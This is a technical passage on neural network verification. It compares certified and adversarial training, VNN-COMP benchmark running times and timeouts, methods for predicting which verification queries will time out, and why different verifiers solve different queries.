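The figure for proofs after adversarial training is extrapolated from the first ten images. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each and proved none of them robust.

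A larger sample also suggests that certifiably trained networks are easier to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared adversarially and certifiably trained networks of the same architecture on the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the branch-and-bound verifier OVAL proved robustness for 1.2 per cent of images on the adversarially trained network and 64.4 per cent on the certifiably trained one. If the unsettled queries ran to the time limit, the adversarially trained network needed an average of more than 400 seconds per image. De Palma's estimated total for the certifiably trained network works out to about 11 seconds per image.

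Certified training evidently made robustness easier to prove without making the network more robust. Over the full test set, the certifiably trained network withstood a strong attack on 70.7 per cent of images, compared with 73.3 per cent for the adversarially trained network. However, some of the adversarially trained network's unsettled images may have counterexamples that the attack missed.

Adversarially trained networks are not always this hard to verify. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, OVAL proved robustness for 17.4 per cent of images on the adversarially trained network at ε = 1/255. That network was trained with a penalty on weight size five to ten times as heavy as the one used for De Palma's other adversarially trained networks, which may have made it easier to verify. On a larger set with 1,000 classes, OVAL did not prove robustness for any images at the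 same ε.

Queries on an ordinarily trained network can be hard or easy. Gowal and colleagues could not obtain useful proofs for an ordinarily trained digit classifier at ε = 0.1, where 27.7 per cent of images were misclassified under attack. At ε = 0.2 the figure was 99.6 per cent, so attacks alone settled almost every query.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Interval training reduced standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91 per cent with ordinary training to 67 per cent on the same architecture. Newer methods use interval bounds more sparingly and rely on branch-and-bound to finish the proofs.

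*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds over only part of the ε-box. SABR first uses an attack to find a harmful input, then places a smaller box of radius λε near that input and inside the original box. It applies interval training to this smaller box. With λ = 0.1, every first-layer range is a tenth as wide as in full interval training. Setting λ = 1 gives full interval training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

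Other methods combine adversarial and interval losses. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) analyses MTL-IBP, whose loss is

(1 − α) × (adversarial loss) + α × (interval loss)

CC-IBP, a related method, mixes the margin found by an attack with the interval bound, which gets weight α, before computing the loss. Even a small α can matter, because interval bounds may be very loose. If the attack finds a margin of 1 and the interval bound is −200, then α = 0.01 gives a mixed margin of 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so the loss still strongly penalizes the loose bound. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

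IBP-R adds a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty is proportional to the total area of the neurons' triangle relaxations, to which each unstable neuron with input bounds l < 0 < u contributes −lu/2. TAPS splits the network, using interval bounds for the early layers and an adversarial attack for the later ones.

None of these losses is guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss from above, so training with them is not certified training in the strict sense, although researchers usually group it there. A low training loss does not prove that the network is robust, so any guarantee has to come from running a verifier after training.

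Mao, Müller and colleagues show the effect at ε = 2/255 in their comparison on the four-layer network. They took the IBP-R accuracies from earlier work.

| Training | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Interval | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

The verifier proved the most images robust for the network with the loosest bounds, so a complete verifier does not need nearly exact interval bounds. The order changes at larger radii. At 8/255, it proved 27.9 per cent of images robust for IBP-R, which had a tightness of 0.124, and 31.2 per cent for SABR, which had a tightness of 0.950.

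Looser bounds leave more work for the verifier. In Mao, Balauca and Vechev's tests at 2/255, the verifier left 0.11 per cent of images undecided with interval training, 1.95 per cent with SABR and 3.28 per cent with MTL-IBP. It still proved robustness for many more images with SABR (63.61 per cent) and MTL-IBP (64.41 per cent) than with interval training, because those networks were robust on enough additional images to outweigh the extra undecided ones.

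### Accuracy and over-constraint

De Palma improved the trade-off further with distillation, in which one network learns partly by imitating another. The method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that brings the last hidden layer's outputs closer to those of an adversarially trained network. The table compares CC-Dist with ordinary and interval training, using figures from Mao, Balauca and Vechev for the latter two. The last two columns give standard accuracy and the share of images proved robust.

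| Images and ε | Ordinary, standard accuracy | Interval | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

Certified training loses much less accuracy on digits. At ε = 0.1, TAPS reached 99.16 per cent standard accuracy, compared with 99.50 per cent for ordinary training, with 98.52 per cent of images proved robust.

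These figures may be slightly optimistic because De Palma, like much earlier work, chose training settings using the test images. Each figure also shows only one possible trade-off between standard accuracy and proved robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best trade-offs each method could reach, and often found better settings than earlier publications used. SABR generally did best at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high proved robustness, but progress in recent years was smaller than reported, especially at larger radii.

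The low accuracies invite the objection that certifiably trained networks may be easy to verify only because they are too constrained to be useful. A network that ignores its input is trivial to verify, and interval training pushes networks toward ignoring their input. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that if interval bounds were exact for a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix could be chosen freely.

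Results from the newer methods largely answer this objection at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist had 14 percentage points higher standard accuracy than interval training and almost 9 points higher proved robustness. If verification required the constraints of interval training, relaxing them should have led to fewer proofs.

Inactive neurons are not a reliable sign of over-constraint either. On digits at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP deactivated more neurons than interval training did, yet their networks were more accurate and were verified on more inputs.

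The objection remains strong at larger radii. At 8/255, CC-Dist misclassified 45 per cent of unperturbed images, and the share of images proved robust was almost the same as with interval training. SortNet, an architecture with a built-in limit on its sensitivity to the input, was proved robust on 40.39 per cent of images, with similar standard accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

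Recovering accuracy also makes verification slower. De Palma estimates that verifying the CC-Dist networks took 55 to 75 per cent longer than verifying those trained with CC-IBP alone. Interval-trained networks are therefore easy to verify partly because of constraints that reduce accuracy, but the newer networks are still far easier to verify than adversarially trained ones.

### Why tighter relaxations can give worse results

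Networks trained with tighter relaxations often end up with fewer proofs than networks trained with intervals. Yet *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) confirms that tighter relaxations prove more on an ordinarily trained digit classifier.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the paradox to the losses that tighter relaxations produce, which can jump, have sharp corners and be very sensitive to small weight changes. These properties hinder training because the gradient guides it well only if the loss changes smoothly.

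Linear bound propagation can produce such a jump when it chooses the slope α of its lower line, h ≥ αz. A common rule sets α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and α = 0 otherwise. For a pre-activation range of [−1, 0.99], the rule gives h ≥ 0. For [−1, 1.01], it gives h ≥ z, which can be as low as −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore lower the bound by 1, and the gradient on either side of the switch does not reflect this drop. The interval bound, max(0, l), is zero in both cases.

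Interval bounds also become much tighter during training, as Gowal and colleagues showed, so their initial looseness matters less than it would on a fixed network. A tighter relaxation already accounts for some cancellation between weights, so training with one may remove less of that cancellation.

The paradox does not hold everywhere. In Mao, Balauca and Vechev's comparison, CROWN-IBP gave higher certified accuracy than interval training on TinyImageNet (22.14 against 19.82 per cent) and, as the earlier table shows, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it gave lower certified accuracy (32.59 against 35.28 per cent). Gowal and colleagues likewise found that training with a linear relaxation beat their interval method only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Smoothing the loss may make tighter relaxations more useful in training, but the most effective methods in Mao, Balauca and Vechev's comparison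 still used interval bounds.

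## Running times and timeouts on benchmarks

Average solving times are a poor guide to a typical query. On many benchmarks, an attack or the first bounds settle a large share of the queries within seconds, others time out, and few finish in between.

### How many queries need a search

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them. SuperSimple, a baseline that tries an attack and then linear bound propagation but never splits, answered 1,551. More than half of those came from SafeNLP. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple answered 32 per cent of the queries.

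| Benchmark | Queries | Average limit (s) | Answered by SuperSimple | Answered by α,β-CROWN | Left open by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 100 | 149 | 150 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 20 | 823 | 1,080 | 0 |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 30 | 147 | 152 | 28 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 | 92 | 186 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 33 | 160 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 | 35 | 177 | 23 |
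| Certified training | 60 | 360 | 11 | 38 | 22 |

On the CORA benchmark, hardly any queries fall between the easy ones and the unsolved ones. α,β-CROWN answered only five more than SuperSimple and left 28 open. ACAS Xu and TinyImageNet have a much larger middle group. Not all queries in that group need splitting, because α,β-CROWN also computes tighter bounds and, unlike SuperSimple, ran on a graphics processor.

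α,β-CROWN answered every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of its 209 failures, 190 came from just five benchmarks, all of them image classifiers: the four in the table with open queries and a set of small vision transformers.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each query had a 100-second limit. Over 141 consecutive queries, the runner-up, Vibecheck, found 21 counterexamples in under 4 seconds each and 88 proofs in 7 to 35 seconds each. Five more proofs took longer, the slowest 68 seconds. The other 27 queries remained unsolved, and no answers came in the last 32 seconds before the limit.

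Even the proofs may involve little search. On one of the two CIFAR-100 networks, many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about 2.5 or about 19 seconds, which suggests that a fixed sequence of bounding steps took up most of the time.

The distribution of running times also depends on the verifier. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, Vibecheck solved all 186 queries, nearly all in under nine seconds.

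Unsolved queries can take almost all of the computing time. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on 500 queries from a benchmark named after the verifier Marabou. The full set took 51.7 hours, and α,β-CROWN solved 193 queries. If each unsolved query ran for ten minutes, which also fits the totals for two other verifiers, the unsolved queries took 51.2 of those hours and the solved ones averaged about ten seconds each. Stopping hopeless runs early could therefore save a lot of time. On another of their benchmarks, however, the same assumption gives an average of 67 seconds for the 868 solved queries, so a sizeable group there must fall between the quickly solved queries and the unsolved ones.

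### Heavy tails

A distribution of running times has a heavy tail if the share of runs still running after t seconds falls more slowly than any exponential function. For example, if this share is 10/t for t above 10, then 10 per cent of runs last longer than 100 seconds and 1 per cent last longer than 1,000. With an exponential distribution whose mean is 10 seconds, only 0.005 per cent would last longer than 100.

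Vibecheck's times on CIFAR-100 do not fit an exponential distribution. Of the 141 queries, 32 were still open after 35 seconds and 27 after 100 seconds. An exponential distribution that matched the count at 35 seconds would leave about two open at 100 seconds.

This does not establish a heavy tail, because nobody knows how long the unsolved queries would have taken. A mixture of easy queries and practically impossible ones would look the same up to the time limit. The search on a ReLU network is also finite, so running times have an upper bound, even if it is far beyond any practical time limit. The evidence therefore only describes the observed running times, and Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers do not understand well why these vary.

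Times can vary between queries, and they can also vary between repeated runs on the same query if the verifier makes random choices. A benchmark can have a heavy tail even if repeated runs on each query do not. Suppose an attack succeeds from a random starting point with probability p. On one query, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the benchmark, the share of queries still open after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is

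1/(n + 1)

The number of attempts needed to solve a query has a heavy tail. After 99 attempts, 1 per cent of the queries are still unsolved, and the average number of attempts over the whole benchmark is infinite.

Restarting a solver helps only when its running time varies between runs on the same query. Suppose each run on a query takes either 1 second or 1,000 seconds, with equal probability. Letting every run finish takes about 500 seconds on average, while restarting after each unsuccessful second takes an average of 2 seconds. If every run on that query takes 1,000 seconds, restarting after each second never produces an answer.

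VeriStable solved more queries when it could restart in a new order, which suggests that search order caused some of its timeouts. Other verifiers use randomness. *FocusBranch*, for example, samples subproblems to predict which search plan will be fastest, so two runs on the same query may follow different plans. The competition's tables list one time per verifier and query, which is not enough to separate the two kinds of variation.

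### Why searches vary so much in length

Search trees can grow exponentially with depth, so moderate differences between queries can lead to large differences in solving time. Suppose a verifier processes 1,000 subproblems per second and has to split every branch of a query d times, which takes about 2^(d+1) subproblems. Of 31 queries, one for each d from 0 to 30, ten finish in about a second or less, six take between 2 and 66 seconds, and 15 exceed a limit of 100 seconds. Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds would solve only three more.

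In this example the depths are evenly spread, yet most of the running times are either very short or beyond the limit. Real trees are less regular, but the example shows how a gap between short runs and timeouts can arise without two distinct kinds of query.

Poor early splits have a similar effect. If the first k splits do not improve any bounds, the verifier repeats the rest of the search in 2^k branches. Ten useless splits at the top make the search about 1,000 times as long, whereas the same splits near the bottom of one branch affect only that branch.

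An early example of this unevenness is a test in which Tjeng and colleagues loosened the neuron bounds. Searches took 650 linear programs on average, but the median was 65. The 0.47 per cent of queries that reached the time limit contributed about a tenth of the average solving time, so most of it came from searches that finished. With the usual bounds, the median number of linear programs was zero and no query timed out.

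The order in which a verifier explores subproblems matters mainly when a counterexample exists, because a proof has to resolve every branch anyway. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* notes that the classic method takes subproblems in the order they were created. If an attack can find the counterexample only after ten splits, the verifier may first have to check more than 1,000 shallower subproblems. A search that always chose the half containing the counterexample would need only those ten splits.

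The study's verifier, Oliva, ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. It ranks a subproblem higher if its bound is further below zero or if it has been through more splits. More splits leave less relaxation error, so an apparent violation is more likely to be real. One version of Oliva always takes the highest-ranked subproblem. The other is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts unpromising choices often at first and less often later, which makes the search less vulnerable to a misleading ranking.

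Across 690 queries about five networks, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing verifiers on digit images and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Typical speedups were smaller. The gains were largest on queries with counterexamples, as expected for a method that changes only the order of the search.

How soon a verifier finds a counterexample may also depend on chance. On the certified-training benchmark, Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to refute a query that no other verifier answered. On another query, SuperSimple found a counterexample in 2.7 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 17, while Vibecheck gave no answer. The verifiers use different attacks, which could also explain these results.

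### How time limits change the results

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its time limits, which can total at most six hours. A benchmark can have six queries with an hour each or 100 queries with 3.6 minutes each. The same rule applied in 2026, when SafeNLP allowed 20 seconds per query and a benchmark of 18 queries about a very large image classifier allowed an average of 20 minutes. Timeout counts are therefore not comparable between benchmarks.

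In 2025 the competition also stopped awarding a bonus for speed. A verifier now gets the same score for an answer after two seconds as for one just before the time limit. Developers therefore have less reason to shorten runs that already finish in time, and some published times may be longer than necessary.

Many studies count each timeout as a run that finished exactly at the limit, then average the times. Suppose ten queries would take 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20, 2,000 and 50,000 seconds.

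| Limit (s) | Solved | Median (s) | Mean with timeouts at the limit (s) | Mean of solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 3.5 | 203.8 | 4.8 |
| 3,600 | 9 | 3.5 | 563.8 | 226.4 |

Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds makes the mean almost nine times as large, although the verifier solves the same eight queries in the same times. The median does not change. Leaving out timeouts can instead make a better result look worse. With the longest limit, the verifier solves one more query, but its average over solved queries rises from 4.8 to 226.4 seconds.

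The median also has limits, because it does not reflect the slowest queries, which take most of the computing time, and it is unknown when more than half of the queries time out. On Kaulen, König and Hoos's Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 307 of 500 queries open, so the median is known only to be at least as long as the time limit.

Time limits also hide large speedups. If one verifier takes 10 seconds and another would take 10,000, the true ratio is 1,000, but with a limit of 100 seconds the measured ratio is only 10.

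The competition publishes cactus plots, which show the number of solved queries against time and avoid most of these problems. If every query has the same limit, a longer limit extends the curve without changing the earlier part. If limits differ, statisticians can treat each timeout as a censored observation, where the true time is known only to exceed the limit. Standard methods for censored data assume that the limit is unrelated to the query's difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark violates this assumption because its deliberately harder queries get longer limits.

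### How filtering changes the results

The choice of queries can affect the share of timeouts as much as the time limit does. To build the certified-training benchmark, its designer first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out, and these took more than 800 hours in total. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the networks.

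The benchmark contains ten queries for each network: two that had taken less than 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 37 per cent of these queries. Some of the increase may come from the shorter time limits, but 30 per cent of the queries were chosen because the same verifier had already timed out on them.

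Other benchmarks exclude only the easy queries. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed every query that basic linear bound propagation could prove. Because of this filter, all 33 of SuperSimple's answers there are counterexamples, which does not mean that quick proofs are rare on those networks. For the vision transformers, the designers also removed queries for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN left 38 per cent of the remaining queries unsolved, but the share of all images that are hard to verify cannot be calculated without the number of queries removed.

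## Predicting which queries will time out

When Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the Marabou benchmark, it spent almost all its time on queries it didn't solve. They built a method that stops a run once a timeout looks nearly certain. Their tests also show which measurements of a query help predict its difficulty.

### Checking a run every ten seconds

The method uses two groups of measurements, or features. Static features, which stay the same throughout a run, include the margin at the original image, the margin at the best input an attack found, the output bounds before any splitting, and the number of apparently unstable neurons. Dynamic features describe the search so far. They include the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the depth of the search tree, the current lower bound on the output, and the time the latest batch of subproblems took.

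A random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a random sample of past queries, uses these features to predict whether a query will time out. Its confidence is the average of the trees' votes. Kaulen and colleagues set a limit of 600 seconds per query and trained a separate forest of 200 trees for each ten-second checkpoint. The method stops a run if the forest's confidence in a timeout is above 0.99, which in practice means that at least 199 of the 200 trees predict a timeout. Otherwise the run continues, and the next forest makes a new prediction from updated features.

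The tests covered 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark, using α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and OVAL on up to eleven benchmarks each. For each combination, Kaulen and colleagues trained the forests on four fifths of the queries and tested them on the rest, rotating until they had tested every query. They first ran all the queries in full, then worked out from the records when the method would have stopped each one.

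### Time saved and answers lost

On average, the method caught 84 per cent of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the solvable queries still running after ten seconds. It lost 41 of the 13,348 answers that the verifiers gave without early stopping, or 0.3 per cent. It saved an average of 64 per cent of the running time, with every combination weighted equally. Total computing time fell by more, from about 1,070 to 240 hours, because the method saved most where timeouts had used the most time.

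A lower confidence threshold saves more time but loses more answers. The table combines the published results for all 27 combinations.

| Confidence threshold | Average time saved | Answers lost | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 506 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 120 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 64% | 41 | 0.3% |

The time that prediction can save depends on how much is spent on queries that time out. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN left 92 of 960 queries unsolved. These took about half of the total time, which is the most that perfect prediction could have saved. Partly because of this limit, the prediction method saved only 30 per cent of the time, although it identified 95 per cent of the unsolved queries.

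The method did worst where it had few examples to learn from. OVAL timed out on only 22 of 980 queries about a small convolutional network, and the method identified 9 per cent of the timeouts it tested. The Marabou benchmark had few slow but solvable queries. Each verifier solved only 11 to 15 queries after the first ten seconds, and the method wrongly stopped about half of VeriNet's.

Lowering the time limit to ten seconds would have worked nearly as well on that benchmark. It would have taken at most 1.4 hours for the 500 queries and lost 11 to 15 answers per verifier. With the prediction method, α,β-CROWN took 2.5 hours and lost one answer, and VeriNet took 6.4 hours and lost eight. Almost every query still running after ten seconds on this benchmark will time out, so high accuracy at predicting timeouts means little there.

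The savings also exclude the time spent on the full-length runs that produce the training data. Suppose someone has 1,000 queries about one network, runs 800 of them in full and uses the method on the other 200. Saving 64 per cent of the time on those 200 reduces the total by only about 13 per cent. The method is worthwhile when many more queries about the same network will follow. Training each forest takes only about 0.16 seconds.

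### Which features the predictions depend on

Kaulen and colleagues measured each feature's importance with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features according to how much each one contributed. They also measured it with an ablation study, in which they removed one feature at a time and repeated the experiments.

For all three verifiers, the most important features mostly described the search tree. For α,β-CROWN, these were the number of subproblems created, the number visited and the current lower bound. Removing them made the method take substantially longer to stop runs that would time out. The initial bounds and the attack margin mattered mostly at early checkpoints, before the search had produced much information.

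The two fully connected digit classifiers were an exception. On these, α,β-CROWN spends up to 240 seconds tightening bounds with a mixed-integer solver. The first bounds and the attack margin were the most important features for these classifiers, and removing them increased the time spent and reduced the number of queries answered.

The margin at the original image added little for α,β-CROWN, probably because the attack margin is a better estimate of how close the query is to a counterexample. It mattered more for VeriNet, whose attack is relatively weak.

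The number of unstable neurons mattered little for both α,β-CROWN and VeriNet. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this is because the number limits the depth of the search tree, and no search gets near that limit in 600 seconds.

Two other things may explain this result. Each benchmark used only one network, usually at one radius, so the number of unstable neurons varied only between images. The other features also contain some of the same information as this count. For example, unstable neurons loosen the first output bound, so a forest that already has this bound may gain little from the count. The result does not mean that unstable neurons have little effect on solving time.

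Exact running times were much harder to predict than timeouts. Kaulen and colleagues used a random forest to predict each query's running time once, after ten seconds. On the digit classifier with five layers, the predictions for α,β-CROWN had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true times. In 18 of the 27 combinations, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76. For all three verifiers on the Marabou benchmark, the predictions had larger squared errors than guessing the average time for every query. König concludes that precise running times seem impossible to predict for new queries, whereas timeouts can be predicted reliably.

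### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues propose a set of measurements that do not require running a verifier. Their Difficulty Profile describes a query by five numbers, calculated from interval bounds and from a sample of inputs x₁, …, x_N in the region. Let μ(x) be the margin at input x, and let g be its gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each input coordinate. The five parts are:

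- Smallest sampled margin: M = min μ(xᵢ)
- Interval gap: G = (M − L) / (|M| + η)
- Unstable fraction: F = (neurons with l < 0 < u) / (all neurons)
- Local-region complexity: A = log(number of distinct rounded values of g/C)
- Effective gradient dimension: D = average of (Σ|gⱼ|)² / (Σgⱼ² + η)

L is the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives on the margin, and l and u are each neuron's interval bounds. C is the largest size of the gradient in the region, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For smooth activation functions, F counts the neurons whose slope varies by more than a set amount.

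For example, the three-neuron network from the first section outputs y = ReLU(z₃) − 0.25, which equals 1.25 − |x| for x between −1 and 1. If the sample includes an endpoint, M = 0.25. Interval arithmetic gives L = −0.25, so G is about 2, meaning the bound is too low by twice the margin. All three neurons look unstable, so F = 1. The gradient takes two values, 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so A = log 2, or about 0.69. With only one input, D is about 1.

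Local-region complexity estimates how many affine functions it would take to describe the margin over the region to a given accuracy. Troxell and colleagues prove, for smooth networks, that the logarithm of this number is at most

d × log(1 + √(2β/τ))

where d is the number of inputs, β measures how much the gradient can vary across the region and τ sets the accuracy. Since β is hard to estimate well, they count different gradients in the sample instead. This count cannot exceed the number of samples. A sample of 1,000 inputs gives A no higher than 6.9, even if the region contains 2^500 activation patterns.

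D is 1 when the margin depends on one coordinate and r when it depends equally on r coordinates. If the gradient's sum of squares stays fixed, quadrupling D doubles Σ|gⱼ| and therefore the estimated drop in the margin over an ε-box, the same square-root effect as in the first-layer rule. D does not count independent directions. It is 784 in the earlier example, where the margin depends only on the sum of 784 pixels and so only one direction matters.

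Troxell and colleagues tried many other measurements. They rejected the numbers of parameters and layers because large networks can be easy to verify and small ones hard. They replaced the number of unstable neurons with the fraction to account for network size. They chose the profile's five measurements partly by how well the candidates correlated with running times and timeouts, which may make the profile look more predictive than it would be on new queries.

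### Queries that are robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues tested verifiers and the profile on the 225 robust queries from their program VeriStress-GT. Earlier sections described five of the program's nine constructions.

Another construction uses pairs of neurons that are each unstable but never both inactive. Their pre-activations are

z₁ = w·x + b₁

z₂ = −w·x + b₂

with biases that make both equal to some γ > 0 at the original input. The terms w·x cancel in the sum, so z₁ + z₂ = 2γ everywhere, and the larger of the two is always at least γ. Over the ε-box, each pre-activation ranges from γ − ε Σ|wⱼ| to γ + ε Σ|wⱼ|. If γ = 0.1 and ε Σ|wⱼ| = 1, both range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are truly unstable.

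Each pair's score is the larger of its two outputs, and the correct class's score is the smallest of the pairs' scores. All wrong classes score zero. The margin is therefore at least γ for every input.

Interval arithmetic misses this because it allows both outputs in a pair to be zero. The triangle relaxation does better. Its constraint h ≥ z gives h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.2 in the example, so the pair's score is at least 0.1 without a split. But taking the smallest score requires more ReLUs, because

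min(r₁, r₂) = r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂)

If two pairs depend on different pixels, r₁ − r₂ can range from −1 to 1. At the original input both scores are 0.1, but the triangle relaxation lets the ReLU output be as high as 0.5, which makes the bound −0.4. So much of the difficulty for tighter relaxations probably comes from combining the pairs. Among the verifiers that could process these networks, the number of proofs ranged from 2 to all 14. A profile that is the same for every verifier cannot explain that difference.

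A further construction gives the correct class a constant score of zero and each wrong class the score

Σ cⱼ ReLU(aⱼ·x + bⱼ) − β, with every cⱼ ≥ 0

The sum is convex, so its maximum over a box occurs at a corner. If the network depends on only a few coordinates, the program can check every corner and choose β so that the wrong class always scores below zero. A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot use this argument. If a ReLU's range is [−s, s], the triangle relaxation allows an error of up to s/2, and the study used up to 4,096 such ReLUs.

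The other two constructions rely on attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. In each, a formula gives an upper bound on how far the attention output can move, and the margin at the original input exceeds the largest effect this movement could have.

### What separates timeouts from solved queries

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the constructed queries and on 120 queries from two competition benchmarks. The verifiers ran on CPUs only, with time limits of 600 seconds for the constructed queries and 360 seconds for the benchmark queries.

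They scored each part of the profile by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved query. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A useful score for the smallest sampled margin would be below 0.5, since small margins should make proofs harder.

Scoring factors separately can hide interactions between them. Troxell and colleagues grouped queries by both the fraction of unstable neurons and the effective gradient dimension, and found that the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small. One explanation is that a verifier can quickly isolate the few coordinates that matter, regardless of how many neurons change phase.

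The mix of queries may also contribute. D can be far below 1 only if the gradient is zero or tiny at many sampled inputs, as it was for the corner queries, where D was close to zero. The low-dimension group may therefore be mostly artificial queries whose difficulty has other causes.

The corner queries give the clearest evidence about one part of the profile, the interval gap. Verifiers slowed down or timed out as the gap grew, even though local-region complexity was zero. Loose bounds can therefore make a query hard even when sampling finds no variation in the gradient. For the paired neurons, harder settings raised the interval gap, unstable fraction and effective dimension together, so their separate effects are unclear.

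The profile offers possible explanations for particular failures on the competition benchmarks. Sixteen queries about digit classifiers had interval gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest of that benchmark. Troxell and colleagues take this as a sign that loose bounds were the main obstacle. On the other benchmark, seven queries had an effective dimension above 1,000, and at most two verifiers could prove each of them. Those dimensions were more than twice any on the digit benchmark, partly because digit images have only 784 pixels and their effective dimension cannot reach 1,000.

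### Comparing the two studies

The two studies measure some of the same things, but only Kaulen and colleagues use information from the search, and only Troxell and colleagues combine queries about different networks.

| | Kaulen and colleagues | Troxell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a counterexample | Margins at the image and after an attack | Smallest sampled margin |
| Looseness of bounds | First and improved output bounds | Interval gap |
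| Unstable neurons | Number | Fraction |
| Variation and sensitivity of the margin | Not measured | Local-region complexity, effective dimension |
| Progress of the search | Subproblems, depth, bounds, batch times | Not measured |
| Networks | Trained, one per benchmark | Mostly constructed, pooled |
| Test | Predictions for held-out queries | Association with timeouts |

Pooling queries from different networks can make a measurement seem better at predicting timeouts than it is within any one network. Suppose that a small network has about 50 unstable neurons per query and times out on 5 of 100 queries, while a large one has about 500 and times out on 80 of 100. Suppose also that, within each network, the number of unstable neurons is unrelated to which queries time out. The AUC is then 0.5 for each network but 0.88 for the two together. The number of unstable neurons could therefore be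 a good guide to which networks are hard to verify, even if it is a poor predictor of which queries about one network will time out.

Neither study shows how well its measurements would predict timeouts on a new network. Kaulen and colleagues' forests may transfer poorly because some of their features depend on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the answer to any query, but it makes the margins and output bounds ten times as large. The same scaling changes the profile's smallest sampled margin but barely affects its other four parts, so those four are better suited to comparing networks.

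Accurate predictions would not show what causes timeouts. A large search tree after ten seconds is a strong warning sign, but although it adds to the running time, it is itself a result of loose bounds or poor splits. The ReluSplitter experiments in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* give better evidence about causes. Troxell and colleagues' constructions also allow controlled changes, but it is uncertain how far results from these artificial networks apply to trained ones. A direct test of transfer would train a predictor with both sets of features on some trained networks and test it on others.

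## Why different verifiers solve different queries

One verifier may time out on a query that another solves in a few seconds. When Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 14 paired-neuron queries from the previous section, PyRAT proved all of them in an average of 21 seconds. Marabou, given ten minutes per query, proved only two. Since the queries were the same, the difference must come from how the two verifiers compute bounds, split and search.

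### Fast bounds or tight bounds

In a given amount of time, a verifier can process many subproblems with loose bounds or fewer with tight ones. Suppose verifier A handles 1,000 subproblems per second and verifier B handles one. A search that splits every branch d times has 2^(d+1) − 1 subproblems.

| Query | Splits per branch, A | Time, A | Splits per branch, B | Time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 seconds | 4 | 31 seconds |
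| 2 | 30 | 25 days | 8 | 8.5 minutes |

Verifier B needs fewer splits than verifier A on both queries, but A works about 2^10 times as fast. B therefore finishes first only when its tighter bounds save at least ten splits per branch.

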